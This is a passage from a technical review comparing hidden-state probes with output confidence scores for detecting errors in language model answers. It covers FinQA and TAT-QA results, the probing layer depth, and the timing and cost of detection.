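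On PopQA, Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states improved on the prompt features by 24.9 points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, because a 4-billion-parameter Qwen gained less than 2 points over the smaller one. Kazei suggests that training does. Llama 3's developers taught it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. The value of hidden states may therefore vary greatly between models of similar size.

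Kazei's baselines also leave out output confidence, so the margins don't show an advantage over it. On the 784 questions, Qwen's average token probability was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with heavy overlap between the two groups.

### A direct test with supplied documents

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports the closest test to retrieval-augmented question answering. Each prompt contained an excerpt from a company's financial filing, with text and a table, and a question such as how much an item had changed. The model had to find one to three values among other figures, reason step by step and calculate the answer. The excerpt was fixed rather than found by a search.

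Wang tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 6,100 questions from FinQA and 1,138 from TAT-QA. The TAT-QA questions are shorter and need less calculation. The main probe is a logistic regression on hidden states averaged over the whole response, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. A second probe uses the hidden state of the last prompt token at the same layer, before the model has written anything.

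The four output scores were P(True) and three versions of token log-probability. Wang also trained a classifier to combine them, using the same labels as the probe, which removes the advantage of training on labels that probes had in several earlier comparisons. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight more sampled answers to the same question all matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident FinQA answers were wrong.

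The table gives AUROC on FinQA, first for all answers and then for confident ones.

| Detector | Qwen, all | Qwen, confident | Llama, all | Llama, confident | Gemma, all | Gemma, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single output score | 0.692 | 0.615 | 0.705 | 0.550 | 0.657 | 0.624 |
| Combined output scores | 0.705 | 0.646 | 0.749 | 0.540 | 0.724 | 0.646 |
| Probe before the response | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.684 | 0.699 | 0.720 | 0.715 |
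| Probe on the response | 0.786 | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.776 | 0.755 |

Over all answers, the probe outperforms the combined output scores by 0.02 to 0.08. Among confident answers the gap widens to between 0.11 and 0.16, mainly because the output scores perform worse. This is partly a result of the test design, since selecting answers that the model repeats eight times removes most cases in which the output would show doubt. However, users are least likely to notice errors in these confident answers.

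Wang also combined the probe with the four output scores, so Li and colleagues' formula can be applied approximately. On FinQA, adding hidden states to the output scores raised the AUROC by 0.089 for Qwen, 0.043 for Llama and 0.072 for Gemma. On TAT-QA, the gains were only 0.010 to 0.023, and the probe alone was statistically indistinguishable from the combined output scores.

Hidden states improved error detection less for the errors that matter most for retrieval than for arithmetic errors. Wang classified a FinQA error as a selection error if the model's reasoning lacked a number needed for the correct calculation, for example because the model had used the figure for another year. Such errors are similar to relying on the wrong supporting fact. Among confident answers, the probe detected selection errors with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76, which was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than that of the combined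 output scores. When the model had the right numbers but calculated wrongly, the probe's AUROC was 0.17 to 0.20 higher.

A probe trained on one of the two datasets lost 0.07 to 0.16 on the other and usually did worse than that dataset's own output scores. A more serious gap is that Wang did not compare the probe with a trained detector that uses the response text. Such a detector came close to the probe in *Localizing Reasoning Failures*, so part of the probe's lead on FinQA might disappear in that comparison.

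### Layer depth

Wang measured the error signal across the full depth of models that were given documents, and Bhatnagar and colleagues did the same for closed-book models. The table shows where the signal peaked or levelled off.

| Study | Model | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
| Wang | Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| Wang | Gemma-2-9B | 28 of 42 | 67% |
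| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Bhatnagar and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 28 of 35 | 80% |

The best layers all come after the first third of the model. Orgad and colleagues also found that middle to late layers usually worked best. The final layer is not always much worse. In Wang's tests, AUROC rose until about two-thirds of the way through the layers and then stayed level, but in Bhatnagar and colleagues' tests it declined towards the end.

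Early layers contain some information about errors, but that information may not reflect how the model read its documents. Wang obtained an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.70 from the embedding layer, which comes before any attention. The average of the response's vectors in that layer records little more than which tokens the response contains. Even a randomly initialised copy of Qwen gave an AUROC of 0.625. So a probe that scores 0.67 in an early layer may have learned that certain words or lengths accompany errors. It would still roughly match the best single output score, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.71.

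Ashuach and colleagues' comparison between models supports this interpretation for closed-book questions. In early layers, a model's own hidden states predicted its errors no better than another model's did. An advantage for the model's own states appeared at 25% to 40% of the depth, around layers 10 to 15, and grew in later layers.

The best layer to probe also depends on what the probe predicts. In Kazei's tests of Qwen3-1.7B, the signal for correctness peaked in the middle of the network, while the signal for whether the model would refuse rather than answer wrongly peaked at the last of its 28 layers. That late signal largely reflected the opening words of the refusal the model was about to write, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff".

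### Timing and cost

An early warning is less accurate than a check on the finished answer because, as *HARISSA* (2026) points out, it can't use what the model wrote. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' results, using the answer raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.07. In Wang's results, it raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.10 over all answers, but by at most 0.04 among confident FinQA answers. An early warning therefore loses little accuracy in finding confident errors, which output confidence is worst at finding.

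For Llama on FinQA, however, the probe applied before the response did worse over all answers than the combined output scores (0.684 against 0.749). The output scores are available only after the model has answered, so a system would have to accept a worse warning to get one earlier.

A detector can also work while the model is writing. On a multiple-choice test with long explanations, the AUROC of Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector rose steadily, by 4.9 points in total, from the first 5% of the response to the end, so most of the signal was present near the start.

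Once trained, a probe takes almost no computation to run. Wang's probe adds one multiplication of two vectors per answer, and Bhatnagar and colleagues' larger detector adds less than 0.1% of the computation for a single token. Token probabilities also take almost no extra computation. P(True) requires a second pass over the question, documents and answer, which takes a lot of computation when the documents are long, and Wang's agreement score requires generating eight more answers.

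The larger difficulty with a probe is getting labeled training data. Wang could label thousands of numerical answers automatically, but people or another model must label answers written in ordinary prose.

Wang calculated what share of errors reviewers would find if they checked the riskiest 20% of FinQA answers, ranked either by a probe trained for the task or by the combined output scores. For Qwen, reviewers would find 45% of all errors using the probe and 38% using the output scores. For confident errors, they would find 40% using the probe and 25% using the output scores. For Llama, they would find 38% of all errors with either method.

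When it is practical to sample eight extra answers per question, the best detection method depends on the model. On FinQA, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.820 for Llama, above the probe's 0.764, but 0.651 for Qwen, below the probe's 0.786. Qwen repeated its wrong answers much more often than Llama did, so agreement between samples seldom detected them.
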